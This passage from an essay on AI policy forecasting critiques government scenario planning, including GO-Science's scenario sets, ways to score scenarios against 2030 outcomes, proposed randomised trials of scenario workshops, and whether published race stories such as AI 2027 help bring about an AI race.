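The review supports Katzke's argument that governments shouldn't rely on one forecast of AI progress. It gives less support to scenario planning, because the scenario writers made the same mistake. The OECD's slowest trajectory was already out of date when it was published. Todd's scores also cover only a short period of rapid progress, which favors people who predicted fast progress. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

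GO-Science's two editions show that the uncertainties in a scenario set can last much longer than the evidence behind them. In 2026 GO-Science reviewed the uncertainties from its 2023 set and decided that they still covered the main questions, though it gave the effect on jobs its own axis. But the evidence was out of date, and GO-Science rewrote all of it. The largest technology companies had more than doubled their spending on infrastructure between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT had grown from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. DeepSeek had ended America's uncontested lead, and US policy had moved from safety towards growth.

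So the 2023 team seems to have asked good questions, although GO-Science assessed its own work. The first edition came out in April 2025, well over a year after the team wrote it, and much of that change had happened by then. GO-Science says that departments have used the scenarios widely and keep asking for them. That shows officials like the scenarios, but evidence that the scenarios changed a policy would be more useful.

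### Why a scenario set is hard to score

GO-Science assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios and says that the real future will include elements from each and could move from one to another. This is realistic, but it makes the scenarios almost impossible to prove wrong as a set. If AI in 2030 is very capable, cheap and badly secured, someone defending the scenarios can point to Take-Off for the capability and Open Frontier for the prices.

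A fairer test would be to score the real 2030 on GO-Science's six axes and count the set as a success if any scenario is within one point on every axis. By that rule, the five scenarios cover 1,220 of the 15,625 possible combinations, or about 8%. This doesn't mean the set has an 8% chance of success, because many combinations are incoherent and some of the rest are far more likely than others. But it does show that "some elements came true" is a much easier standard to meet than "one of these futures came true". GO-Science could publish such a rule and name the scorers now, so that the standard isn't chosen in 2030 by judges who already know the outcome.

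Scenarios can also be too broad to be useful, even when one of them matches what happens. Five scenarios that together fit any future would give a hospital no idea what to buy. Scenarios that all turn out wrong can still help, because a ministry that prepared for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might have bought the spare computing power that it later needed for something else.

The best test of scenario planning is therefore the decisions that follow it. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have been a good occasion to compare how quickly organisations with and without scenario exercises restored their services. But well-run organisations are more likely both to hold exercises and to keep backups, so the exercises might not explain a faster recovery. Phelps and his co-authors had the same problem with companies.

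Researchers could avoid this problem with a randomised trial. They would give scenario workshops to half of a set of hospitals or local councils and an ordinary planning day of the same length to the other half, then test a year later whether each organisation could switch to another AI model. They would need about 160 organisations in each half to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share able to switch, by the usual statistical standards. A government doesn't have that many ministries, but a large country has enough hospitals, and the trial would cost far less than a badly chosen national AI contract.

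### Whether stories of a race help to start one

Scenarios can change the future they describe, an effect known as reflexivity. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip companies then planned around it because they feared falling behind, until it became, in Gordon Moore's words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts could work the same way, by attracting money and talent and signaling urgency to governments.

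A story about a race seems especially likely to do this. An American official who reads that China will steal the leading model has a reason to want secrecy and speed. A Chinese official who reads in the same story that Washington may be seeking permanent dominance also has a reason to hurry. Both countries could end up racing without wanting to, because each expects the other to race. In the transport experiments, experts came to prefer investments that suited the scenario they had been given. That makes this effect more believable, since a secret national project looks like a good investment in a race scenario.

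The first argument against blaming fiction for an AI race is that there are many other reasons to race. AI companies would compete for customers and armies would want better weapons even if nobody had written such stories. Warnings can also prevent what they describe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want readers to avoid the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. If readers do, the story will look like a failed prediction, which is another reason to score it carefully.

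A scenario in which the US government takes over the leading AI developers could also make nationalisation either more or less likely. It makes the idea easier for a senator to propose, but it also gives the companies a reason to offer officials early access to their models in the hope of avoiding a takeover.

The events of 2026 are some evidence that published stories didn't closely guide officials, because the stories rarely had a government step in over anything as minor as a jailbreak. They could still have had a vaguer influence by making people in Washington readier to treat a new model as a matter of national security.

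Researchers could test part of this cheaply. Before a tabletop exercise, they could give some officials a story about an AI race, others a story about cooperation and the rest a neutral briefing, then compare how often each group chose to restrict or accelerate AI. This would only measure how the stories affect people over an afternoon, not how they affect countries over a decade, but it would be better evidence than the analogies both sides mostly rely on now.

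Until someone runs that experiment, it seems safest to assume that scenarios have a modest influence, and that a single famous story has more influence than a set of scenarios. That makes the shortage of scenarios about a deliberate halt or early cooperation more worrying, because officials who want to avoid a race have far fewer scenarios to read.
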